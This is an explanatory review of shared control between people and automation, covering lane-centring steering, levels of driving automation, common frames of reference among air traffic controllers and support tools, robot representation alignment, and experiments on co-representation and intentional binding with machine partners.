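# Shared representations between people and automation, and how conflicting intentions undermine control

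## What does it mean for a person and a machine to share control?

In shared control, a person and an automated system steer the same car, aircraft or robot at the same time. Automation, broadly defined, is any system that does all or part of a task a person would otherwise do. Engineers have studied how people and automation divide such work since the 1960s. Psychologists came to the subject later, through research on what gives people the feeling that they control their own actions. Both lines of research address a practical problem, which is that the person and the machine each act on an internal picture of the situation and the goal, and those pictures can conflict.

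When a car on a motorway has lane centring switched on, a camera tracks the lane markings, software computes the steering angle that would bring the car to the middle of the lane, and an electric motor turns the steering column towards that angle. The driver's hands are on the wheel too. As long as the driver is happy in the middle of the lane, the two efforts add up and the driver may hardly notice the motor. But if a lorry drifts close on the left and the driver wants to move half a metre to the right, the software's target is still the middle, so the driver's hands and the motor pull against each other.

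### Sharing, trading and supervising

In the late 1970s Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked on undersea robots, distinguished sharing control, where a person and a computer are both active at once, from trading it, where they take turns. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) narrows the definition of sharing. It requires the person and the machine to act together within one continuous loop of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under ideal conditions. A lane-departure buzzer doesn't meet this definition because it never steers. Stability control doesn't meet it when it makes corrections too fast for any driver to make alone.

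Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car in front, is mostly traded control. The driver lifts the foot from the pedal and takes over again when the system reaches its limits. Abbink and colleagues describe a trial in dense traffic around Minneapolis–Saint Paul in which drivers constantly had to take over. They had to disengage and re-engage the system each time speed fell below 40 miles per hour, and brake themselves whenever the car needed to slow by more than 2.5 metres per second squared. The drivers preferred a form of shared control, an accelerator pedal that pushed back against the foot according to the gap ahead. Their main reason was annoyance with the switching, so the trial is better evidence about comfort than about safety.

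In supervisory control, the machine acts while the person sets its goals, monitors it and can intervene. The idea goes back to a 1967 article on remote robots by William Ferrell and Sheridan. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, treat it as a special form of traded control, because a supervisor who spots danger takes over. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review of 195 robotics papers, note that early writers instead counted shared and traded control as kinds of supervisory control. The review uses "shared control" and "shared autonomy" interchangeably. Because the terms vary this much, asking who acts when in a particular system is more useful than relying on its label.

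Even with two parties on one steering wheel there are two quite different designs. In haptic shared control ("haptic" means through touch) the motor and the hands both apply torque to the same physical wheel, and the wheel settles wherever the two torques take it. In the simplest version the motor's torque is

$$T = k(\theta^* - \theta)$$

where θ is the wheel's present angle, θ* is the angle the software has computed, and *k* is a stiffness that the designers choose. A large *k* makes the motor hard to overpower, while a small one gives only a nudge. Either way the driver feels a disagreement in the hands as soon as it arises.

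In input-mixing shared control, software blends the driver's steering command with the automation's and sends the result to the road wheels. If the two commands have equal weight and the driver steers 4 degrees right while the automation steers 4 degrees left, the car goes straight, and the driver can't feel why through the steering wheel unless the designers add feedback. Abbink and colleagues object that this design leaves final authority with the machine, which may work while the automation is reliable but causes trouble when the driver needs to overrule it.

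### Levels of automation

Engineers also grade systems by how much of the task the machine performs. Sheridan and Verplank proposed an influential scale in 1978. The usual scale for cars, from the standards body SAE International, runs from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while the driver does everything else. At Level 3 the system drives, but the person must respond to its requests to intervene. Level 4 removes that duty under certain conditions, and Level 5 removes it everywhere.

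Lane centring alone is therefore Level 1, and lane centring with adaptive cruise control is Level 2. According to a chart from SAE (2021), a person using either is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals. Lane keeping *assistance* has a similar name but steers only briefly, when a car is leaving its lane by mistake, and SAE's *Driver-Vehicle Interface Considerations for Lane Keeping Assistance Systems* (2024) classifies it as Level 0.

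These levels describe who is supposed to do what, which can differ a good deal from who is determining the car's path at a given moment. As SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains, someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. The levels also do not determine whether control is shared or traded, since one car can do both. Flemisch and colleagues describe an experimental scheme called H-Mode, modelled on riding a horse. In "Tight Rein" the person has about 80 per cent of the control and the machine 20, and in "Loose Rein" the proportions reverse. Person and machine share control in both settings, and they trade shares when they switch settings.

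### Representations and intentions

A representation is an internal state that stands for some part of the world and guides behaviour. The driver and the software each need a representation of the road. The software estimates the curve ahead and the car's position between the markings. The driver has a rough sense of both, and also knows much that the software may not, such as that the lorry is wobbling, that there is a junction in two kilometres, and that the passenger gets carsick. To share a representation, the driver and the software need compatible models of the situation, the task and each other's goals, but the models need not be identical. The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc called this a common frame of reference when cooperating agents build it and keep it up to date.

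An intention is a representation too, of a goal or an action, and it guides behaviour towards what it represents. Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, distinguishes three levels of it:

- A distal intention sets an overall goal, often well in advance. The driver intends to reach the airport by leaving the motorway at the next junction.
- A proximal intention ties the plan to the scene in view. The driver intends to move into the right-hand lane now, behind that van.
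- A motor intention specifies the movement itself: how far the wrists turn, how hard the hands grip, how quickly they correct.

Higher-level intentions normally trigger lower-level ones and stay active afterwards. While the hands turn the wheel, the distal intention still determines whether the manoeuvre makes sense (it may not if the flight has been cancelled), and the proximal intention adapts it to the van's speed. Not every action needs all three levels, since people often act spontaneously or out of habit.

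Motor intentions differ from the other kinds because people have little conscious access to them. Pacherie cites an experiment by Yves Rossetti and co-workers, who asked people to point at a target and to stop if it changed colour. On some trials the target changed colour and jumped sideways at the same time. Participants were surprised and frustrated to find that, within a window of roughly 200 to 290 milliseconds, their hands swerved to the new position instead of stopping. The philosopher Chiara Brozzo has objected that such states are not proper intentions, since they are largely closed to consciousness and do not connect with a person's beliefs and other plans. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, concede that they are stretching the word. They defend this use by arguing that the higher levels constrain motor intentions and usually catch their errors, which keeps behaviour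 consistent with the person's plans.

The word "intention" can perhaps apply to machines too, if it is used broadly enough. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, leave open whether a machine can really form an intention, but they accept that some artificial systems have internal states with some properties of low-level intentions, in that the states represent a goal and the system uses them to correct its actions. People also tend to explain a machine's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, which Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, and these attributions may be wrong.

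A machine's "intention" can mean the goal state, plan or target value it is working towards, such as zero distance from the lane's centre. This definition doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. Two intentions conflict when their outcomes cannot both happen. For example, a car cannot be in the middle of the lane and half a metre to the right of it at the same time.

The three levels also help to identify where a driver and a machine disagree. Lane centring has a target position but no destination, so the software has no counterpart to the driver's distal intention to take the exit. If the driver steers towards the exit without first overriding the system, the motor resists. Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. A navigation system might have the same destination as the driver and still propose a lane change at a moment the driver thinks reckless.

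### Having control and feeling in control

Flemisch and colleagues say an agent has control when it influences a situation so that the situation develops towards, or stays within, the agent's preferences. A driver's actual control is the extent to which their input determines where the car goes. This differs from the sense of agency, which *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes as the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, outside events. Healthy people rarely doubt that they control their own arms. Their feeling of control over outside things, such as a car, changes much more easily, and it is the part that matters for driving.

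How much control people feel they have can differ from how much they actually have. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, participants watched themselves in a mirror while a hidden person behind them reached forward, so that the person's hands appeared where their own would be. Participants felt more control over the hands' movements when they heard each instruction before the hands carried it out, even though they made none of the movements themselves. Hearing the instruction afterwards did not have this effect.

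For a long time, the leading explanation of the sense of agency was the comparator model, which psychologists adapted from engineering accounts of movement. According to the model, when a driver wants to be further right, the brain turns this desired state into a motor command to the arms and hands. An internal model uses a copy of the command, the efference copy, to predict how much the wheel will resist and how far the lane markings will drift sideways. As the hands move, the eyes, skin and muscles supply the actual feedback, which the brain compares with the prediction. If the two match, the movement feels like the driver's own doing. If the wheel is stiffer than predicted and the markings barely shift, the prediction error weakens the feeling of control.

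People may never notice small errors. Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod had people draw a line to a target while a computer secretly bent the line on the screen. When the bend was slight, participants corrected for it without noticing and reported that their hand had moved as the screen showed. They began to monitor the hand consciously only once the bend exceeded about 14 degrees on average. A driver might likewise not notice small corrections from a lane-centring motor, but this is a guess, because the computer in the experiment added a fixed distortion and had no goal of its own.

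The comparator model does not easily explain the mirror experiment. Participants felt some agency even though they sent no motor command and so had no efference copy on which to base a prediction. Wen and colleagues conclude that the brain must draw on more than movement signals for outside events, and they single out whether the person reaches the goal. In one of Wen's studies, people moved a dot around a screen under a delay that made the game very hard. They felt more control when a program discarded their mistaken commands than when it carried out every command. The program used less of their input, but the dot went where they wanted it. Wen and colleagues suggest that drivers may work similarly, since a car with steering assistance will seldom move exactly as the driver's body predicts. Their sense of control would then depend on a higher-level comparison between what the car does and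 what they intended.

### Measuring the feeling

The most obvious way to measure whether people feel in control is to ask them for a yes or no, or for a rating on a scale. In *Me and we*, van der Wel (2015) asked people after each round of a video game to rate how far they had felt in control, from 1 to 10. Such a rating is a judgment of control. It is direct and easy to collect, but people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently, even if the conditions feel much alike.

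Intentional binding is an indirect alternative. When people act voluntarily and the action has an effect a moment later, they tend to perceive the two as closer together in time than they were. In the standard procedure, a participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds and reports where it was when a key press or tone occurred. Some blocks contain only key presses and others only tones, which gives a baseline for each. In the remaining blocks, the key press causes a tone 250 milliseconds later, and the participant reports the time of one or the other.

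Some invented numbers show the arithmetic:

| Event | Judged time when alone | Judged time when the press causes the tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 5 ms early | 15 ms late | 20 ms later |
| Tone | 15 ms late | 35 ms early | 50 ms earlier |

In this person's perception, the press has moved 20 milliseconds towards the tone (action binding) and the tone 50 milliseconds towards the press (effect binding). The perceived gap is 200 milliseconds instead of the 270 expected from the baselines, so total binding is 70 milliseconds.

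Binding is thought to reflect agency largely because it did not occur when people's movements were involuntary. Patrick Haggard and Sam Clark used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make people's fingers twitch onto the key just as they were about to press it themselves, and the tone followed as usual. Researchers still dispute what binding measures, and *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that the link between binding and agency holds in human pairs but not in human-computer pairs. Binding is also hard to use in a car, where steering is continuous and an artificial delay between wheel and road would spoil the driving. Asking for a rating interrupts the driver, so ratings suit the end of a drive better than the moment when the driver and the motor work against each other.

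### Two meanings of "mode"

People's ratings of control also depend on whether they judge a joint action, and their control over it, from the group's standpoint (the we-mode) or by their own contribution alone (the I-mode). In van der Wel's example of a rowing crew, the coxswain who steers and the rowers who pull should feel similarly in control if they all judge in the we-mode. In the I-mode, how much control they feel should depend on their role in the boat.

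These modes are ways of judging an action, and a pilot cannot select the we-mode with a switch. An autopilot's operating modes, by contrast, are machine settings that a pilot can select with a switch, and they determine how the aircraft responds to an input. Go-around mode, for example, makes the autopilot climb away from an abandoned landing. H-Mode's Tight Rein and Loose Rein are settings of the same kind.

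## What must a shared representation of the situation contain?

Hoc worked out what cooperating agents need to represent by looking at how they interfere with each other. *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems* (Debernard, Guiost and colleagues, 2009) quotes his definition of cooperation, which sets two conditions. Each agent pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures. Each also tries to manage that interference to make the other's activity, or a common task, easier.

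Interference here means any effect, helpful or harmful, that one agent's activity has on the other's. Hoc, Young and Blosseville (2009) apply this definition to cars in *Cooperation between drivers and automation*. They count mutual conflict as negative interference and mutual control as positive interference, as when a driver brakes for a cyclist the software has missed.

The definition doesn't require a common goal, so two strangers merging on a motorway satisfy it if each adjusts a little for the other. A basic lane-centring motor meets the second condition less fully because it leaves the driver to manage nearly all the interference. Hoc allowed for such cases by adding that real situations may only partly satisfy the symmetry in his definition, since otherwise hardly any machine would count as cooperating.

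### Three levels of cooperation

Hoc distinguished cooperation in action, cooperation in planning and meta-cooperation.

During action, the agents deal with local interference as it comes up. A driver who feels the wheel pull left tightens their grip, works out what the motor is steering towards, and either gives way or steers against it. This takes seconds and requires only a representation of what the other agent is doing now and why.

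In planning, the agents build and maintain their common frame of reference, which lets them avoid many clashes between their intentions. Suppose a car's software suspends lane centring whenever the indicator is on. A driver who knows this can signal before an exit to keep the car from pulling against the steering.

Meta-cooperation depends on models of oneself and of the partner, which take weeks or years to form. For example, a driver who has learned that the system runs wide in tight bends, and that they react slowly after an hour on the motorway, might take firm hold of the wheel before reaching a tight bend.

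The common frame of reference contains the state of the process the agents are controlling (here, the car and the traffic around it), their common goals, their plans, and the allocation of functions (who does what). The last three concern the agents' joint work rather than the outside world, so better sensors alone could not supply them.

Debernard and colleagues give a finer list, which they base on the engineer Jens Rasmussen's model of how people solve problems. In air traffic control it runs as follows:

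- Information: the positions, heights and speeds of the aircraft.
- Problems: two aircraft are going to pass too close to each other.
- Strategies: turn one of them behind the other.
- Solutions: turn it 30 degrees left at 22:35.
- Commands: the instruction that the controller actually sends to the pilot.

A strategy leaves the angle and the time open, so two controllers can agree on the strategy and still disagree on the solution.

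### What controllers' talk revealed

The main evidence for the common frame of reference comes from people working with people. In *Role of a Common Frame of Reference in Cognitive Cooperation*, Hoc and Carlier (2002) studied what a computer would need to share the work of finding and resolving conflicts between aircraft. They had two radar controllers manage heavy traffic in a single sector of simulated airspace, an arrangement they describe as artificial, and analysed what the two said to each other. They identified the elements of a common frame of reference from these conversations and concluded that building and updating the frame was a crucial part of the controllers' cooperation.

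They also found that the frame helped the controllers detect and resolve interference implicitly. For example, a controller who knows that a colleague is about to turn an aircraft left can keep their own aircraft out of that space without either of them needing to mention a clash. This is hard to study from recorded talk, because silently resolved interference leaves only indirect traces.

Debernard and colleagues report a separate experiment that describes controllers' talk in more detail. Six teams, each with two tactical controllers and one planning controller, managed realistic simulated traffic. The researchers divided the aircraft between the two tactical controllers and barred each from instructing the other's aircraft, so they had to cooperate whenever a conflict involved aircraft from both sets. The researchers sorted the tactical controllers' remarks into four categories: supplying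 something to the common frame, requesting something, detecting an interference between one's own frame and the common one, and resolving it. In one exchange, a controller pointed out two aircraft, and ten seconds later the other proposed turning one behind the other. The researchers coded the first remark as supplying a problem and the second as supplying a strategy.

Supplying information made up 58 per cent of the coded remarks and requesting it only 15 per cent, so the controllers mostly volunteered what the other needed. When they had to resolve an interference, one controller imposed a view in 58 per cent of cases, one accepted the other's view in 19 per cent, and they negotiated in 23 per cent. Controllers in heavy traffic have little time to negotiate, and about three quarters of these negotiations were about strategy.

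Timing also seemed to matter. Debernard and colleagues divided the approach to each conflict into five-minute periods. One team that supplied a lot of information early had very few interferences later. Another supplied little in the first two periods and had its interferences close to the conflict, when they were most dangerous. These two teams are only illustrations, and better controllers may both supply information earlier and have fewer interferences.

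All the partners in both studies were human. Debernard and colleagues infer that efficient cooperation with a machine also needs a common frame of reference. That is a reasonable basis for a design, but studying how controllers talk to other people can't test it.

### Common ground, mutual predictability and shared mental models

Several other ideas overlap with Hoc's. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) builds on the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation. Klein and colleagues argue that people who act together must be able to predict one another's actions (interpredictability), have enough common ground, and be able to redirect one another when conditions change (directability). Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties hold mutually. It includes what they bring to the activity (such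 as training and conventions), what has happened publicly since it began, and its current state.

Much of this also belongs in a common frame of reference, since goals and roles appear in both accounts. Common ground adds mutuality. Klein and colleagues illustrate this with a convoy of two cars, adapted from a paper by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he will follow Alice. A go-between tells Alice about the plan, but Bob isn't sure that she has agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may conclude that she is lost and drop out, and she may circle back to look for him. Although both represent the same plan, the convoy fails because Bob doesn't know that Alice is committed to it.

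Klein and colleagues call the missing element a Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to support the coordination, repair misunderstandings and give notice before leaving. They also insist that common ground is a process of testing, updating and repairing mutual understanding, which is never perfect. Hoc uses his term for the representation itself, and treats maintaining it as an activity directed at that representation. The difference is partly one of emphasis, but it matters for machines because engineers can install a representation at the factory, while repair has to happen on the road.

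Mutual predictability is different again because it concerns what the parties can do with their knowledge. Klein and colleagues regard common ground as perhaps its most important basis. One-way prediction does not require common ground, since a driver can predict exactly when a level-crossing barrier will fall without having any common ground with the barrier.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a shared mental model as the overlap between team members' individual models of the task, the tools and the team. The review extends the idea to teams of people and AI, where the overlap should also cover how the system works and what each party is good at. This overlap can exist without anyone being aware of it. For example, two pilots who trained on the same autopilot at different schools share a mental model of it before they meet. They gain common ground about it once each can assume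 that the other had the training, and a common frame of reference for today's flight once they have agreed where they are going and who is flying. A shared mental model is closest to Hoc's meta level because it consists largely of lasting knowledge, while the common frame of reference changes from minute to minute.

### The common work space

Each agent keeps its own representation, so a common frame of reference has no single location. In *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control*, Guiost, Debernard and colleagues (2008) point out that controllers talk less by guessing what a colleague is thinking, and that these guesses are sometimes partly wrong. Guiost and colleagues propose a common work space, a display where every agent, human or machine, can read and add to the shared part of these representations.

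An earlier support tool, SAINTEX, showed why a shared representation might be necessary. It could resolve simple conflicts between two aircraft by its own strategy, from detection to the final instruction. A controller might count a third aircraft as part of the same problem, because turning one of the pair would send it towards the third. The controller and the tool then had different representations of the conflict, and the tool's solution could hamper the controller. Controllers had limited trust in SAINTEX and wanted to be able to take back conflicts they had already given it.

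In the next project, AMANDA, controllers defined each problem themselves as a "cluster" of aircraft on the display and could attach a strategy to it. A program called STAR then calculated a trajectory to carry out the strategy. If the trajectory created a new conflict, STAR added the interfering aircraft to the cluster as a warning. Controllers could respond by adding constraints or by telling STAR to ignore that aircraft because they would handle it themselves. The display also had a column for problems that a controller was still working out and did not yet want to share.

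Three pairs of professional controllers tried the system with twice the usual number of aircraft. They created a cluster for 93 per cent of conflicts. With STAR switched on, they gave it a strategy or a timed instruction for 75 per cent of the clusters and delegated 63 per cent of those, but only 24 per cent completely. STAR turned aircraft away and later sent them back to their routes, but in many cases the controllers sent them back sooner. STAR kept aircraft at least 12 nautical miles apart, while the standard was 6. So a controller and STAR could work from the same cluster and strategy but treat the conflict as over at different times.

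Guiost and colleagues report that the conflict alarm never went off, and they credit the support tools with reducing workload. The questionnaire scores reported by Debernard and colleagues don't support the workload claim. Controllers reported a significantly heavier load in one of the two arrangements with STAR than with STAR disconnected, and no significant difference in the other. Three pairs are too few for firm conclusions, and the trial can't isolate the display's effect because the display was present in every condition.

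The idea has spread beyond control rooms. *Common Work Space or How to Support Cooperative Activities Between Human Operators* (Pacaux-Lemoine and Debernard, 2007) applied it to fighter aircraft. *A common Work Space for a mutual enrichment of Human-machine Cooperation* (Millot and Pacaux-Lemoine, 2013) proposes extending the display to support a whole team's situation awareness, meaning the team's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next.

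### What a driver and a car each represent

An invented example shows how a driver and a car's automation can share some of these contents but not others. The car is in the right-hand lane of a motorway, with a simple system providing lane centring and adaptive cruise control. The driver has set 120 kilometres per hour, but a van ahead is holding the car to 100. A lorry is wobbling on the left, and the driver means to leave at an exit 600 metres ahead.

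| | Driver | System |
|---|---|---|
| State of the process | Wobbling lorry on the left, van ahead, exit in 600 metres | Lane markings, distance from the lane's centre, gap to the van and how fast it is closing |
| Goals | Take the exit and keep clear of the lorry | Zero distance from the centre, a two-second gap, 120 km/h when the lane is clear |
| Plan | Keep to the right of the lane, then slow down on the slip road | Steering and speed for the next few seconds |
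| Allocation of functions | The system steers and keeps its distance; the driver takes exits | Steering on, cruise control on, hands on the wheel |
| Model of the partner | Believes that the system has detected the lorry and will make room | Force on the wheel and position of the pedals |

The software's model of the situation leaves out the lorry. When the lorry drifts closer, the motor still holds the car in the middle of the lane, and the driver has to push against it. A sensor that covered the next lane, and software that used its data, could add the lorry to the model.

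No sensor would resolve the difference in goals between the driver and the cruise control. When the car turns onto the slip road and the van continues along the motorway, both correctly detect that the van is no longer ahead. The cruise control therefore accelerates towards 120 just when the driver wants to slow down for the bend, so their target speeds conflict even though their representations of the road agree.

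The gap in the model of the partner is harder to notice from the driver's seat. The driver sees the lorry and knows where the car should go, but waits because they assume the system will move over. When it doesn't, the driver has lost a second or two in which a gentle push on the wheel would have been enough. Human-factors researchers call such moments automation surprises. The system's model of the driver can also be wrong. If the software detects hands only by the force they put on the wheel, it will warn an attentive driver with a light grip on a straight road to hold the wheel.

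### Is "shared" the right word?

Lane-centring software updates the values in its model many times a second, but it doesn't change the list of things it represents. Its designers chose that list, or the training that produced it, before the car was sold. If the lorry isn't on the list, the driver can't add it while driving.

By the standard of Klein and colleagues, this falls well short of sharing. They expect each party to a joint activity to look for breakdowns in understanding and help repair them, and here only the driver does so. But plenty of joint steering requires no repair. If the software's estimate of the lane's position matches the driver's, and both steer toward the middle, compatible models are enough. It is fair to call such models "shared", as long as the word isn't taken to mean that the machine will detect a misunderstanding and help correct it.

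AMANDA falls in between. Its designers fixed what kinds of things STAR could represent, but the controllers decided which aircraft made up a problem and could correct STAR's representation of it. Debernard and colleagues thought that going much further would be very difficult. They argued that two people can negotiate using brief symbolic explanations, whereas a machine needs everything spelled out in operational terms.

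Robotics researchers have since worked on changing the list. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot carrying a mug of coffee. The robot may represent how efficient its movement is but leave out the angle of the mug, which the person cares about a good deal. They argue that robots should explicitly aim to learn the person's representation as well as the task. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a 2023 survey, describes two main approaches in robotics. One is to build in an explicit structure, such as a set of features. The other is to train the robot to go directly from input to behaviour and let it pick up the features implicitly.

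To say how well two representations match, researchers need a measure that works without opening anyone's head. *What Matters to You?* (2023) uses judgments of similarity. Let φ be an encoder, which turns a video **o** of the task into a series of points, and let *d* be the distance between two such series. The encoder's representation then consists of every triplet in which the first video is closer to the second than to the third:

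$$S_\phi = \{(\mathbf{o}^i, \mathbf{o}^j, \mathbf{o}^k) : d(\phi(\mathbf{o}^i), \phi(\mathbf{o}^j)) < d(\phi(\mathbf{o}^i), \phi(\mathbf{o}^k))\}$$

The robot's encoder aligns with the person to the extent that it groups the videos in each triplet as they do. Suppose that in video A the robot carries the mug upright along the left side of a table, in B it does the same along the right side, and in C it goes left but tips the mug. If the person cares about spills and groups A with B, an encoder that mostly tracks position will mismatch on this triplet because it groups A with C. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) pursues the same aim by using people's preferences to adjust the robot's visual representation.

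A person can also tell the robot what it has got wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) observes that a demonstration shows a robot how to behave but not why. Its method, FLEX, uses language models to turn a spoken or written correction into one of three edits to the robot's features: adding a missing one, generalising one that is too specific, or masking one that is irrelevant. Someone might tell the robot to keep the mug away from the laptop, and later explain that they meant all electronics. The researchers tested FLEX on two-dimensional navigation, on tabletop tasks with a robot arm, and in a study that used people's natural wording and demonstrations on a real robot. FLEX is a step towards the negotiation that Debernard and colleagues found hard to build, though correcting a robot arm's idea of a task is much easier than settling a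 disagreement at motorway speed.

Some work on "human-robot alignment" addresses a different problem. *HARP-VLA* (2026), for example, brings a model's encodings of human and robot videos closer together so that the robot can learn skills from footage of people. A robot trained this way could imitate a person's movements very well and still have no representation of what the person wants now.

The methods that address the problem cover only part of what Hoc included in the common frame of reference. They bring the robot's representation of the task closer to the person's, but they don't cover the division of work or the person's model of the robot. For example, someone who has just corrected the robot about the laptop may wrongly believe that it will now look out for the cat.

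## Do people represent a machine partner's task as they do a person's?

A driver who expects lane centring to make room for a lorry has a model of the machine, though a wrong one. Psychologists have studied how readily people form such models, and whether they form them for machines as they do for people. They have relied mainly on laboratory experiments that measure how much a partner's task slows a person's own reactions and how strong intentional binding is when a partner takes part.

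### The joint Simon task

The reaction-time measure grew out of the Simon task, which one person does alone. Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, describe a version in which the participant presses a right-hand key for a green circle and a left-hand key for a red one. The circle can appear on either side of the screen, but only its color determines the correct key. People still respond faster when it appears on the same side as that key, which is called the Simon effect.

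Most explanations assume that a circle on the left primes the left-hand response. If the circle is green, the participant has to overcome that response to press the right-hand key, which takes time. So the effect should disappear when there is only one response to make, and it usually does. A participant who presses the right-hand key for green circles and ignores the red ones is about equally fast wherever the circle appears.

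In the joint version, a second person sits on the left and handles the red circles. The participant still responds to one colour with one key, yet the effect returns, and they are slower to respond to a green circle on the partner's side. Natalie Sebanz and co-workers reported this in 2003, using pictures of a pointing hand with a red or green ring on its finger. They inferred that people represent the partner's half of the task alongside their own, so that a stimulus on the left activates the partner's response and interferes with their own. Psychologists call this co-representation. It is surprising because participants don't need to represent the partner's half of the task to do theirs.

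The effect has held up well among people. *A four-level meta-analysis and review of the joint Simon effect* pooled 274 measurements from 80 studies, with 7,042 participants, and found a standardised effect of 0.60, or 0.72 for the measurements closest to the original design. Psychologists usually call effects of that size medium to large, though they amount to a few hundredths of a second at most.

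### Computers, robots and a waving cat

When Sahaï and her co-workers assigned the red circles to a computer, the effect did not appear. Tsai and co-workers varied only what participants believed. They told participants that an unseen partner was either a person or a computer, though it was always a computer program. Only participants who thought they were working with a person showed the effect.

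Sahaï and colleagues review a study with a similar result, in which participants sat next to Tombatossals, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and two arms. The effect appeared when the experimenters introduced the robot as an intelligent, active agent, but not when they introduced the same robot as a machine that followed a fixed programme. One possible explanation is that people represent a machine's task once they credit the machine with intentions.

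Stenzel, Dolk and colleagues (2014), in *The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality*, separated two possible causes of the effect that usually occur together, the partner acting intentionally and the participant seeing the partner cause something. In their first experiment, a partner either pressed a button or rested a finger on a button that a computer pulled down. The effect was 16 milliseconds with the active partner and a non-significant 3 milliseconds with the computer-driven button.

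In the second experiment, the partner wore an electrode cap and kept her finger below the moving part of the button. The experimenters told half the participants that she controlled the button with her brain signals, and the other half that the computer controlled it. Participants who heard the brain-signal story rated her as acting more intentionally (2.3 against 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 4), but neither group showed a reliable effect. Stenzel and colleagues conclude that, for the effect to occur, people need to perceive the partner as the physical cause of the event, and that believing in an intention isn't enough. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small influence of intention. Stenzel and colleagues acknowledge that people with no experience of brain-controlled devices may struggle to see anyone as the cause of what such a device does.

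Some partners in these experiments had no task to represent. Dolk, Hommel and colleagues (2014), in *The joint Simon effect*, report that a Japanese waving cat and a ticking metronome also produced the effect. They explain this by referential coding, which requires only a noticeable event to one side of the participant. A participant alone with one key has no reason to think of it as the "right" key. When something else happens on the left, the participant has to distinguish their own action from it, most easily by location. The participant then codes their response as "right", which clashes with a green circle on the left.

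Several other findings favour this account. Autistic participants show a normal joint Simon effect. So do patients with damage around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes who fail tests of understanding other people's beliefs, at least when an experimenter tells them to take the partner's action into account. Practising with reversed keys beforehand reverses the effect. It stays reversed with a new partner but not when the two partners swap seats, so the spatial layout seems to matter more than who the partner is. *When co-action eliminates the Simon effect* describes an experiment with the rubber-hand illusion, in which stroking a false hand in time with a person's own hidden hand makes the false one feel like theirs. The joint effect was larger when the partner's hand felt separate than when it felt like the participant's own, the opposite of what would be expected if the effect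 came from absorbing the partner's action into one's own planning.

Dolk and colleagues' account can also explain the studies of belief. They argue that the more alike two actions seem, the harder they are to tell apart, and the more people rely on location to distinguish them. On this account, a robot with human-like intentions produces a larger effect than a deterministic one because it seems more like the participant. The account may be too flexible, since almost any social influence can be redescribed as similarity. The meta-analysis concludes that the effect at least partly reflects a social representation of the partner. Both could be right if a general mechanism for telling actions apart is sensitive to what people think of the partner.

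The joint Simon effect is weak evidence, however it is interpreted, for a shared representation in the sense used in the air traffic studies. At most, it shows that a participant has registered which colour goes with which key on the other side. It doesn't show whether the participant knows the partner's goals, plans or limits. Even between people, co-representation doesn't extend to everything. *No evidence for shared representations of task sets in joint task switching* tested pairs whose task involved switching between rules and found no sign that they shared representations of those rules. The joint Simon task also doesn't closely resemble steering, because a driver and a lane-centring motor act on one wheel and have no separate keys to tell apart.

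The partner's aims may matter too. Dolk and colleagues cite work in which telling people to outperform each other eliminated or sharply reduced the effect. None of these studies tested whether this holds for machines, but if it does, people might represent a machine partner's task least when its goal opposes theirs.

### Binding when the partner is a machine

The joint Simon task measures interference between two actions. Intentional binding, the shortening of the perceived time between an action and its effect, seemed to be a way to test whether people also feel some agency over what they do with a partner.

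In 2011 Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall had pairs of people share a space bar. Whoever pressed first triggered a tone 200 milliseconds later, and the other had to press as soon as possible afterwards. Only the first to press reported feeling responsible for the tone, but both showed binding. Obhi and Hall suggested that when two people cooperate, they automatically form a joint identity, a "we", which gives each some agency over what either does.

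Their second study replaced the human partner with a computer. The participant sat on one side of a curtain and tapped a touchpad whenever they liked, and a tone followed after 200 milliseconds. They believed the partner behind the curtain could also trigger the tone by tapping first. In fact the participant always triggered it, and the experimenters gave random feedback after each trial about who had caused it. With a human partner, participants showed binding whether they thought they or the partner had caused the tone, but with the computer they showed none, even on trials where they were convinced they had caused it themselves.

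The ordinary binding of one's own actions would be enough to explain the result with a human partner, without a joint identity, because, as Sahaï and colleagues point out, the participant made every tap. The result with a computer partner is stranger, because the tap, the tone and the delay were the same, yet believing that the partner was a computer apparently removed the binding for the participant's own action. Sahaï and colleagues suggest that knowing what kind of partner one has can override the signals from one's own movement.

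Sahaï's own experiment added a time estimate to the joint Simon task. Each correct response triggered a tone 400, 900 or 1,400 milliseconds later, and participants estimated the delay aloud. They gave shorter estimates for a human partner's responses when they were doing the other half of the task than when they only watched. Taking part made no difference to their estimates for a computer partner's responses.

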